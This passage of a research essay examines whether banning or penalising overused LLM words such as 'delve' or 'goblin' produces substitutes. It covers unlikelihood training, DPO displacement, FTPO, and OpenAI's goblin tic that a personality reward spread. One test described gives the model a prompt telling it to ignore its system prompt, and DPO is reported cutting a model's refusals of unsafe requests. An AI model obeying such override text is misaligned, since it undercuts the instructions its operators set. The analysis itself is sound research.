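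*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also measures how often stories open with the same four words. For the typical model, the most common opening accounted for 2.7 to 4.4 per cent of stories, and for the most repetitive model it accounted for 22 per cent. In one case, the instruction to avoid clichéd names raised the most common opening's share from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent. The paper doesn't name the model or language, but the case is probably a smaller group of stories, because 32.5 per cent is above the highest share for any whole model. It may be one model's English stories, since each model wrote about 80 of them per condition and 26 and 43 out of 80 would give these percentages, but this is a guess.

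The example is presumably one of the most extreme among many, so chance may have exaggerated the increase. The increase also isn't substitution among openings, because the instruction concerned names and didn't forbid any opening. If the instruction did cause the increase, it made an unrelated tic more common.

Asking for a different plot doesn't seem to work much better. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed each of ten models the stories that it and similar models had written, and asked it for one as different as possible. A program trained to compare plots then identified which of two stories was closer to a third. Models repeated their own plots somewhat less, but their stories were still much closer to one another than to stories people had written from the same prompts.

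### From names to phrases

It is still a hypothesis that these results carry over to phrases. Replacing a phrase may require a new sentence, and the other differences between names and phrases could have opposing effects. A model can always invent another name, such as Zorvath, but far fewer verbs could replace "delve" in introducing an essay on the Silk Road, so a ban might concentrate more of the old uses on a single replacement. However, an essay can leave out the announcement of its topic, whereas a story usually has to name its heroine. Banning a phrase could therefore reduce such announcements instead of just changing their wording.

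Varied replacements also help less with phrases than with names. Using a different name in each of fifty stories solves the problem, but fifty essays that each announce their topic with a different verb would all still open with an empty sentence.

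## What happens when training penalises a phrase?

A ban in a prompt or a sampler works only while somebody applies it. Training can make "delve" less likely permanently because it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute its logits. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that gives a high value when the model produces unwanted output, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to lower that value. The probability removed from "delve" goes to other tokens, and which ones depends on the loss.

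### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always took the most probable token, 43 per cent of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. Their remedy adds a penalty for each unwanted token $c$,

$$L = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

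which is close to zero when $c$ is improbable and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches 1. In one version, the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text. In another, the model writes a continuation and the penalty falls on the sequences it repeats. A developer could penalise "delve" with the same formula.

The penalty names no successor, so the softmax formula determines which tokens benefit. Each step moves the logits in these proportions:

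$$\Delta z_c \propto -p_c \qquad \Delta z_i \propto \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}\, p_i$$

The logits of all the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. A block multiplies all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, but this penalty multiplies the likelier ones by a larger factor, so the ratio between likelier and less likely tokens grows with each step. The table applies the penalty to the invented probabilities used earlier, assuming that each logit can move independently and that "all else" consists of a hundred equally likely tokens.

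| | Before | "delve" blocked | Penalty applied until "delve" is at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "dive" | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| "explore" | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.24 |
| All else | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.17 |
| The three verbs together | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.83 |

The penalty has almost eliminated "delve", but the model now announces its topic more often. Blocking a word at a single generation step can't cause that kind of shift to a different habit.

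In a real network, the logits depend on shared weights, so they don't move independently. When the training text comes from human authors, the full loss also rewards the word that the author wrote next. If the penalty and reward have equal weight and "delve" has a probability of 0.40, the reward affects the other tokens more than the penalty does, so the logit of the author's word rises and those of "dive" and "explore" fall slightly. All the other logits rise only if the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. The human text can therefore teach the model to leave out the announcement. When the penalty is applied to the model's own continuations, there is no human text to guide it, although Welleck and colleagues alternated such steps with ordinary training.

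Their models repeated themselves less, and human evaluators preferred their output to that of other common methods. But counting repeats would miss the substitution in an essay that opens with "delve into" and later uses "dive into", because neither phrase is repeated. The researchers had noticed a similar problem with random sampling, which reduces exact repetition but leaves a model that "often prefers semantically similar phrasing".

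### What direct preference optimization leaves open

DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ its probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and doesn't constrain what happens to all the others.

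Suppose the chosen continuation is "compare" and the rejected one is "delve". Training could end in either of these invented outcomes:

| | Before | Near-synonyms gain | "compare" gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "compare" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| "dive" | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| "explore" | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All else | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Loss, with $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.535 | 0.535 |

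In both outcomes, "compare" ends up four times as probable as "delve", so the loss is the same. In the middle column, though, the chosen word, "compare", has become less probable, and "dive" now has most of the probability.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred answer during training. In its experiments, models had to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. The models first had a short round of ordinary training on the preferred answers, then DPO on one prompt at a time. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. The tokens that gained probability included "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability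 of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The Llama result is benign because the model still agrees with the statement, although a search for the exact string "Yes" would make it look as if it had stopped. Benign displacement still preserves a verbal tic if the chosen word is itself a near-synonym of "delve".

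### Which words gain

A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its unembedding, and represents the text so far by another list. The token's logit measures how well the two match. If $W_z$ is the unembedding of a token $z$, Razin and colleagues show that, for a single training example with one-word answers, the log-probability of any third token changes at a rate that depends on

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

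apart from a term that is the same for all third tokens. The subtraction cancels whatever the chosen and rejected words have in common. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so training on that pair does little to reinforce negativity, and "Yes" can gain.

The same reasoning suggests how to choose a pair for "delve". If unembeddings had only three numbers, for announcing a topic, suggesting water and making a claim, "delve" and "explore" would both be (1, 0, 0), "dive" would be (1, 1, 0) and "argue" would be (0, 0, 1). If "dive" is chosen over "delve", the difference is (0, 1, 0), so "explore" scores 0 and a word like "swim" gains. If "argue" is chosen, the difference is (−1, 0, 1), so "explore" and "dive" both score −1 and fall behind. A developer who wants fewer announcements would therefore do better to pair "delve" with a plain statement. This is only a prediction, because real unembeddings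 have thousands of numbers without such tidy meanings.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues devised a score that measures how similarly a model represents the two answers internally. In two public preference datasets, training on the pairs with the highest scores made the chosen answers less likely, while training on those with the lowest made them more likely. Similar answers also caused a problem when the researchers trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop.

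In longer answers, another effect appears once the chosen and rejected answers contain different words. Training at each position in the rejected answer then only lowers the probability of the token there. That token's logit falls in proportion to $1 - p_{y^-}$, while every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability $p_i$, so the most probable remaining token gains the most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) called this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one in which the model is most confident.

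The unlikelihood penalty weakens as the unwanted token becomes rare, because $p_c$ appears in both of its terms. DPO weakens only as the gap between the two answers widens, so it may keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would hardly ever give. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, identifies such easy rejections as the condition for squeezing. If this holds for tics, training against clichés that the model rarely uses could strengthen the ones it uses often.

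A third answer can become more probable even when the chosen one does too. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability can shift to outputs that were already likely before training. In its experiment, DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of an output that was already likely. Displacement remains an open problem, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for versions of the loss that avoid it.

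Penalising a phrase could also make its near-synonyms less likely, which would limit substitution. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step made answers similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely and barely affected unrelated ones. If training also makes answers similar to a rejected one less likely, a penalty on "delve" would make "dive" less likely too. These experiments measured whole answers or one-word replies, so they don't establish whether penalising a phrase makes its near-synonyms more or less likely.

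### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech and colleagues designed a loss, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), to reduce overused phrases. Each training example contains the text before a banned phrase, one rejected token and several chosen ones. Their sampler creates an example whenever it goes back to replace a banned phrase, recording the phrase's first token as rejected and other plausible tokens for that position as chosen.

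According to Paech's documentation for *Auto-Antislop*, the program removes banned phrases from the alternatives and discards the example if none are left. The published settings are stricter, requiring at least four chosen tokens. They also thin out examples with very common rejected tokens and, less strongly, those with very common chosen tokens, so that a few phrases don't dominate the training.

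FTPO therefore trains the model towards specific replacements, drawn from the model's own next-best options. After "In this essay, we will", "dive" would be a chosen token unless it was on the list, and training would make it more likely. "Compare" would also be chosen if it was probable enough. Under these settings, an alternative needs only a hundredth of the top token's probability.

The loss has three parts. The first rewards the model for ranking each chosen token $c$ above the rejected token $r$. With $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ as the gap between their logits and $m$ as the desired margin,

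$$L_{pref} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c} \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

In the published settings, $m$ is 2. If "delve" has a logit of 2 and "dive" has a logit of 1, the gap ("dive" minus "delve") is −1 and "dive" gets full weight. The weight falls to 0.5 at a gap of 1 and to 0 at a gap of 2, when "dive" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "delve". The loss stops increasing the gap at that point, while DPO has no such cut-off.

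The other two parts tether the logits to their values before training, $z^{ref}$. For the set $T$ of chosen and rejected tokens, the tether is loose:

$$L_{target} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|z_j - z_j^{ref}| - \tau, 0\right)^2$$

These logits can move by $\tau$, which is 0.5 in the published settings, without any penalty. The tether for the set $N$ of all remaining tokens allows no free movement:

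$$L_{nontarget} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{ref}\right)^2$$

The total is

$$L_{FTPO} = L_{pref} + \lambda_1 L_{target} + \lambda_2 L_{nontarget}$$

with $\lambda_1$ at 0.05 and $\lambda_2$ at 0.4. Paech and colleagues tether logits instead of probabilities because any large change to "delve" alters the probabilities of all other tokens. A tether on probabilities would push unrelated logits around to compensate.

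### How far the logits move

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b on 10,000 examples with different settings to see what each part of the loss contributes. Training stopped when 95 per cent of the chosen tokens outranked the rejected ones. The three middle columns show the average change in logits. Before training, writing quality was 67.8 out of 100.

| | Suppression | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Writing quality |
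|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 | 67.9 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 | 19.6 |
| No tether on chosen and rejected | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 | 39.7 |
| Strong tether on chosen and rejected | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 | 69.7 |

Without the tether on chosen and rejected tokens, the average logits of the chosen, rejected and other tokens all fell. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this doesn't make every token less probable. Relative to the other tokens, the chosen tokens' logits rose by 0.26 and the rejected tokens' fell by 5.14. Under the standard settings, the chosen tokens' logits rose by 1.49 relative to the others, which multiplies their odds against an unrelated token by about 4.4. FTPO therefore strongly favours a handful of replacements as well as removing the rejected token.

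Suppose that these average changes apply to the invented probabilities, and that the chosen tokens are "dive", "explore", "compare" and "trace", with the last two starting at 0.05 each. "Delve" would fall from 0.40 to 0.005, while "dive" would rise from 0.20 to 0.41 and "explore" from 0.15 to 0.31. The combined probability of these three topic-announcing verbs would fall from 0.75 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 under a block. The combined probability of "compare" and "trace" would double, from 0.10 to 0.21, but most of that gain would come from unrelated tokens. A developer could change this result by adding "dive" and "explore" to the list, which would exclude them from the chosen tokens.

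The run with a margin of 16 has the highest suppression in the table, at 98 per cent, but by far the worst writing. It scores so high because its output degenerated into repetitions of single words, which rarely contain a listed phrase.

### Four methods compared

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO, their sampler and a token ban that used a logit bias of −100. They tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns on gemma-3-12b, with 1,000 stories for each combination. GPT-5 scored writing quality on grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall impression. The lexical diversity score combines several measures and sets the untrained model at 100.

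| | Patterns listed | Suppression | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0% | 67.8 | 100.0 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

The sampler suppressed every listed pattern and slightly improved the writing score, but it slowed generation. The token ban damaged the text most, lowering its quality score to 28 with 8,000 patterns.

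DPO and FTPO learned from the same examples, but DPO could use only one chosen token from each. The difference in quality also depends on $\beta$, which was 0.1 in this comparison. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with $\beta$ at 1.0 lost less than 1 per cent in quality but suppressed only 74.7 per cent of the patterns, against 94.4 per cent for FTPO. Protecting quality therefore made DPO less effective. FTPO was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, which deteriorated so easily that the researchers trained only its output layer. Suppression there reached just 66.4 per cent.

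The suppression rate counts only listed patterns, so it would be 100 per cent even if every "delve" became an unlisted "dive". The writing-quality score might reflect a substitute that recurs within one story, but GPT-5 scored each story separately and could not detect a phrase that appeared once in each.

Lexical diversity fell to 73.9 with DPO, which means the model used a narrower vocabulary. The squeezing effect would predict this, but general deterioration could also cause it. FTPO's scores rule out a similar collapse, but the model could still have developed new favourite words, since swapping one overused word for another leaves the size of the vocabulary unchanged.

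### Did new favourites replace the old ones?

The software that Paech and colleagues published is well suited to answering this question. It profiles the stories a model writes without a ban, then those it writes from the same prompts with the ban in place. According to Paech's documentation, each round produces a table of overused words, tables of word sequences and a file of newly banned entries.

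The developers' comments in the settings file mention new slop and recommend two rounds, but they don't show how much new slop emerged. The second round's file of new bans wouldn't show this either, because the published settings add no bans after the first round, so the file would be empty whatever the model wrote.

Even a long file of new bans would not prove substitution. The first round bans at most 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. Once those are gone, the word that ranked 1,001st moves to the top without becoming any more frequent, which is persistence rather than substitution. Only comparing each word's rate before and after the ban can distinguish the two, and the tables of overused words should allow this. Paech and colleagues state in the conference version of the paper that they have released all their code and results datasets. If these include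 the tables from both rounds, researchers can look for single-word substitutes without running a new experiment.

The paper contains one indirect result. Paech and colleagues made a new slop fingerprint of gemma-3-12b after FTPO, then grouped models and several human authors by how similarly their overused words and phrases ranked. The FTPO model was closer to the human authors than any other model tested was.

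This is evidence against the model having replaced its old favourites with clichés typical of other models, such as "flickered" or "voice barely a whisper", because its profile would then probably have stayed close to theirs. But the comparison uses ranks, which don't show whether a text's most overused word has an overuse ratio of 3 or 3,000. Banning the phrases that most models share is also bound to make a profile less like those of other models. A new favourite as peculiar as Hemlock, the name that Gemma 3 27B adopted under a ban, could top the list without making the model's profile more like the others. The grouping therefore doesn't show how strongly the FTPO model overuses its new favourites.

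Other people's fine-tuned models provide weaker evidence. *Gemma 4 12B StyleTune*, which replaces a model's output layer with one trained on stories selected to be free of clichés, uses 56 per cent fewer clichés than the original in responses to 200 roleplay prompts. The two models share only 16.8 per cent of their three-word sequences. This is weaker evidence of fresh phrasing than the developer suggests, because two batches of stories from the same model would also share only some of their sequences, and new phrases can be just as repetitive.

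Results for a German version of gemma-3-12b, trained with FTPO for marketing copy, suggest that penalising phrases can make writing worse in other ways. Featherless (2026), a hosting company, reports in its description of *gemma-3-12b-it-antislop-de* that the original model produced 38.64 listed phrases per 1,000 tokens, or 21.04 when instructed to avoid clichés. The trained model produced 6.27 with the same instruction. Yet the trained model scored 60.6 for "structure slop", compared with 33.7 for the original with the instruction. The description doesn't define that score, and the results appear to rest on only 36 texts. The trained model also made more grammatical mistakes, so its higher score may reflect damage from training rather than new formulas replacing the old phrases.

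Paech and colleagues have also published their trained English model. According to its description, *gemma 3 12b it antislop*, the method targets overused words and phrases but not "stylistic or thematic slop". Because both this model and the original are available, researchers could find where the original writes a banned phrase and see what the trained model writes there instead.

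## Does removing the cause of a tic prevent substitutes?

A penalty on "delve" leaves in place whatever led the model to favour the word, perhaps raters' taste for a polished tone. Removing the cause of a tic might also prevent substitutes, because the near-synonyms would lose their advantage along with the original word. OpenAI has described in unusual detail one attempt to do this for a tic involving goblins.

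From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, people who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to autonomous agents, noticed that the model called software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Examples in Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) include "a little perf gremlin", meaning a performance problem, and "an even shorter goblin version" of an answer. "Gremlin" stands for a fault in the first example, but "goblin" means almost nothing in the second. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* compares this kind of use to "thingy".

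### How one reward spread the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

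The increase in creature words was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were especially common in responses to users of "Nerdy", one of several personalities that people could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension" with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which makes such mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

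The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that mentions of goblins rose 3,881.4 per cent under the Nerdy personality from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and fell 3.2 per cent under the default one. Android Authority reported a nearly 40-fold increase for ChatGPT as a whole, but that figure evidently applies only to Nerdy. If Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same and the other personalities changed as little as the default, goblins became only about 2.8 times as frequent overall.

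To find the cause, OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, compare outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the difference in score was. It's also unclear from the comparison whether the reward favoured the words themselves or a general playfulness that often came with them. This matters for substitution because a reward for playfulness would also favour many other whimsical words.

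The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. This is hard to reconcile with the figures for the default personality, since a proportional transfer should have steeply increased its mentions of goblins between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The two measurements may come from different training runs or different kinds of prompt. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread, because it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

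OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a playful answer that earns a high reward may contain a goblin. If the developer trains on that answer, the model learns to mention goblins as part of good writing and does so more often, and some of these new answers may enter the next round of data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but it doesn't report training the model with and without them, so the loop's contribution is unknown.

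### Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons

OpenAI investigated further and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how it distinguished legitimate uses from tics, and counting the words isn't enough to do this.

OpenAI's report shows that one reward encouraged a family of words. It does not show that raccoons became more frequent as substitutes for banned goblins, the way "Hemlock" replaced "Tiber". The ban OpenAI wrote for Codex already listed all four additional creatures, so OpenAI had identified them by then, and the report mentions no earlier ban that could have produced them. However, Techflie reports that an OpenAI engineer answered a complaint about GPT-5.5's gremlins with "I thought we fixed this sorry", which may refer to some earlier measure. Even the link between the reward and the raccoons is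 partly inferred, since the published audit covers only "goblin" and "gremlin".

### The instruction in Codex

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids any talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request clearly calls for it. Gizmodo found the sentence twice in the prompt.

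A list of six names alone would still have allowed badgers and imps. The general phrase after it rules those out too, and the exception lets the model answer a question about pigeons. But the instruction covers only creatures. Engineers also describe strange behaviour in code as "cursed", and a model could call a bug "cursed" or "haunted" and make much the same joke without breaking the instruction.

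The same prompt similarly bans platitudes in which the model promises to do one thing "rather than" an obviously bad one, as well as the version with "not". Banning both wordings blocks an easy substitution that the Antislop sampler's regular expressions would miss.

OpenAI has not published the rate of creature words with and without the instruction. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins after an update meant to curb them, but that is only one user's experience. A small independent test, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the Codex prompt. One question asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n".

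| | No system prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | goblin 8, gumption 1, grin 1 | gumption 3, galleon 3, green 2, gallon 1, grin 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | goblin 3, gumption 3, glean 1, glisten 1, green 1, grin 1 | glean 5, gumption 2, galaxian 1, glisten 1, gloamin 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | garden 9, green 1 | gumption 7, garden 3 |

"Goblin" disappeared and no other creature replaced it, although "griffin" and "gibbon" would both have fitted. A broad reading of the instruction should produce this result. The test supports little more than that, because GPT-5.5, in the last row, had no goblins to suppress and its usual answer still changed from "garden" to "gumption". The Codex prompt contains much more than the creature rule, and any of it might have caused these shifts. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 also went from calling goblins "bad" in all ten runs to calling them "good" in all ten.

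Another question asked for a creature starting with "g" and told the model to ignore its system prompt. GPT-5.2's goblin answers fell from five to one, while giraffes rose from five to seven and griffins from none to two. GPT-5.4's goblin answers rose from none to three. The rule forbids little when the question itself asks for a creature, and ten runs are too few to tell such changes from chance.

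Asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, with or without the prompt. The test's author took the scarcity of goblins as evidence that they did not come from human feedback, and suspected coding personas instead. But all the runs used high reasoning effort, and Arena, a website for evaluating models, found "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" rising in GPT-5.5 mainly when that mode was off. Arena said its traffic carried no instruction against gremlins, so its count describes the habit without suppression, and a matching count under the ban is missing.

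### Changing the reward and the data

OpenAI's first remedy was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking used "goblin" and "gremlin" less often. Retiring the personality removed the setting in which the habit was strongest, but it did not retrain the model. If former Nerdy users then saw "goblin" as rarely as other users did, total use of the word would have fallen by about 66 per cent. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured "goblin" and filtered out training data containing creature words.

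A simple model shows why removing a reward can work better than banning a word. Many forms of reinforcement learning raise the reward while holding the model close to a reference copy. If word $i$ has the reference probability $p_i^{ref}$ and the reward $r_i$, the best trade-off is

$$p_i = \frac{p_i^{ref} \, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{ref} \, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how tightly the training holds the model to the reference. Suppose that a model needs a word for a fault in some code, that the reward favours every creature equally, and that $r/\beta$ is 3 for creatures and 0 for plain words. The reward then multiplies the odds of each creature against a plain word by about 20. All the probabilities here are invented.

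| | Reward in place | "goblin" banned, reward kept | "goblin" and "raccoon" banned, reward kept | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| "goblin" | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| "raccoon" | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "imp" | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Creatures together | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Banning one creature word makes the remaining ones more frequent. Without the reward, all three become rare at once. "Goblin" keeps a small probability, so the model can still use it where it is relevant.

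The last column assumes a reference copy that never learned the habit. If its fine-tuning data already contained goblins, as GPT-5.5's did, removing the reward would leave the habit learned from that data. The developer has to clean the data as well, and filtering it by a list of words can lead to substitution again. If a filter removes "goblin" and "raccoon" but lets "imp" through, the model learns much the same thing as in the third column. OpenAI refers only to "creature-words", so it is unclear which words its filter covered.

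It is also unclear how much of the reward OpenAI removed. If it dropped the whole Nerdy reward, training would no longer favour "cursed" and other whimsical words, or mentions of goblins. A reward for playfulness would still favour the whimsical words if OpenAI only corrected the preference for creatures.

### Telling a shared cause from substitution

To help distinguish a shared cause from substitution, OpenAI could publish the rates of "goblin", "raccoon" and the other creature words at successive stages of training and in successive models. If the words share a cause, their rates should rise together while the reward is in use and fall together after it is removed. If "raccoon" is replacing "goblin", its rate should rise once a measure against "goblin" takes effect. Both could happen, since a reward can make all the words more common and a later ban on some can shift use towards the others.

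An experiment with the Codex prompt would give a clearer answer. The same model would work on the same coding tasks under three versions:

1. the prompt without its creature rule;
2. the prompt with a rule against goblins and gremlins only;
3. the full prompt, with six names and the general phrase.

If raccoons are more frequent in the second version than in the first, the narrower ban caused substitution. The third version would show whether naming the whole class prevents it. OpenAI has published a command that makes the first version easy to run by deleting every line that mentions goblins and leaving the rest of the prompt intact. The count should also cover unlisted creatures and words such as "cursed".

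Only OpenAI can test the reward directly. It could take outputs that contain "goblin", replace the word with "raccoon" in one copy and "bug" in another, and score all three versions. If the raccoon copy scores as well as the original and the bug copy scores worse, the reward favours creatures in general. If both copies score worse, the reward favours "goblin" in particular, and the model's use of other creatures needs a different explanation.

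### Later models and other corrected habits

Models trained entirely after the correction would show whether it worked, but OpenAI's public accounts of their style haven't settled this so far. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) promises more focused answers and less unnecessary formatting, but doesn't mention creature words. The update also left the version of the model in Codex unchanged. In September, OpenAI described improvements to stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI illustrated these improvements with selected examples and gave no overall rate of tics. A lack of complaints about goblins would be weak evidence that the correction worked, because the models could overuse a word that isn't a creature instead.

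OpenAI had removed an unwanted habit before, in 2025, by withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to validate users. Its standard evaluations and preference signals had not detected the problem. Restoring the previous version removes whatever the update introduced but also brings back that version's own habits, so it provides little evidence about what happens when training continues after a correction.

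Xiaomi dealt with a different kind of repetition in September 2026. Its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro sometimes repeated tool calls (requests to another program, such as a search). Three days after the launch, Xiaomi replaced the model with a version meant to repeat itself less, and published a diagnosis two days later. Wu and colleagues explain that Xiaomi standardises the format of the arguments, then counts a repetition only when one response calls the same tool with the same arguments more than once. If the new version repeated a search with slightly different wording, or in its next turn, Xiaomi's measure would show an improvement even though the model was still repeating its work.

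## Did other words replace "delve" in published writing?

The use of "delve" also rose and then fell in published writing, and researchers can date both changes in scientific papers fairly closely. But this was not a controlled experiment, so they rarely know which authors used a model, which model it was, or whether anyone had told it to avoid the word.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The longest record comes from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026, about 115.5 million words. They counted 17 marker words that earlier researchers had selected for their steep rise in abstracts after 2022. The baseline was the rate in 2021 and 2022. Papers for the 2024 conference, submitted in September 2023, were the first that authors could have written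 with ChatGPT.

Eleven of the 17 words had more than doubled by 2024, while five common connectives, included as a control, stayed level or declined. By 2026, only six of the 17 were at more than twice the baseline, and seven of the original eleven had fallen below it. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" also rose and then fell back. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23, and "emphasize", "nuance" and "enhance" stayed high.

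If seven of the eleven early risers fell below the baseline, only four can be among the six words that were still high in 2026. At least two of the six must therefore have doubled after 2024, but Kosch and colleagues don't identify them.

Vocabulary did not become plainer after "delve" declined. The average word length in CHI papers stayed within 0.2 letters of 5.2 from 1982 to 2020, then rose to 5.4 letters in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026, with no sign of a reversal. Models can't be the whole reason, because the increase began in 2021 or 2022, before any CHI author could have used ChatGPT. CHI also abolished its page limits in 2021.

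Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv after March and April 2024, around the time researchers first identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which had attracted less attention, continued to become more common.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, followed 638,937 abstracts up to April 2026. Three of their four collections came from arXiv (artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology) and the fourth from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. For each word they fitted the monthly rate $f_t$ with

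$$f_t = a + b\,t + c\,A_t + d\,S_t + e_t$$

Here $t$ numbers the months, $A_t$ changes from 0 to 1 at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, $S_t$ counts the months since the release, and $e_t$ is the error. The coefficient $d$ is how much steeper the trend became. They report $d$ per year, in units of the word's monthly standard deviation before the release.

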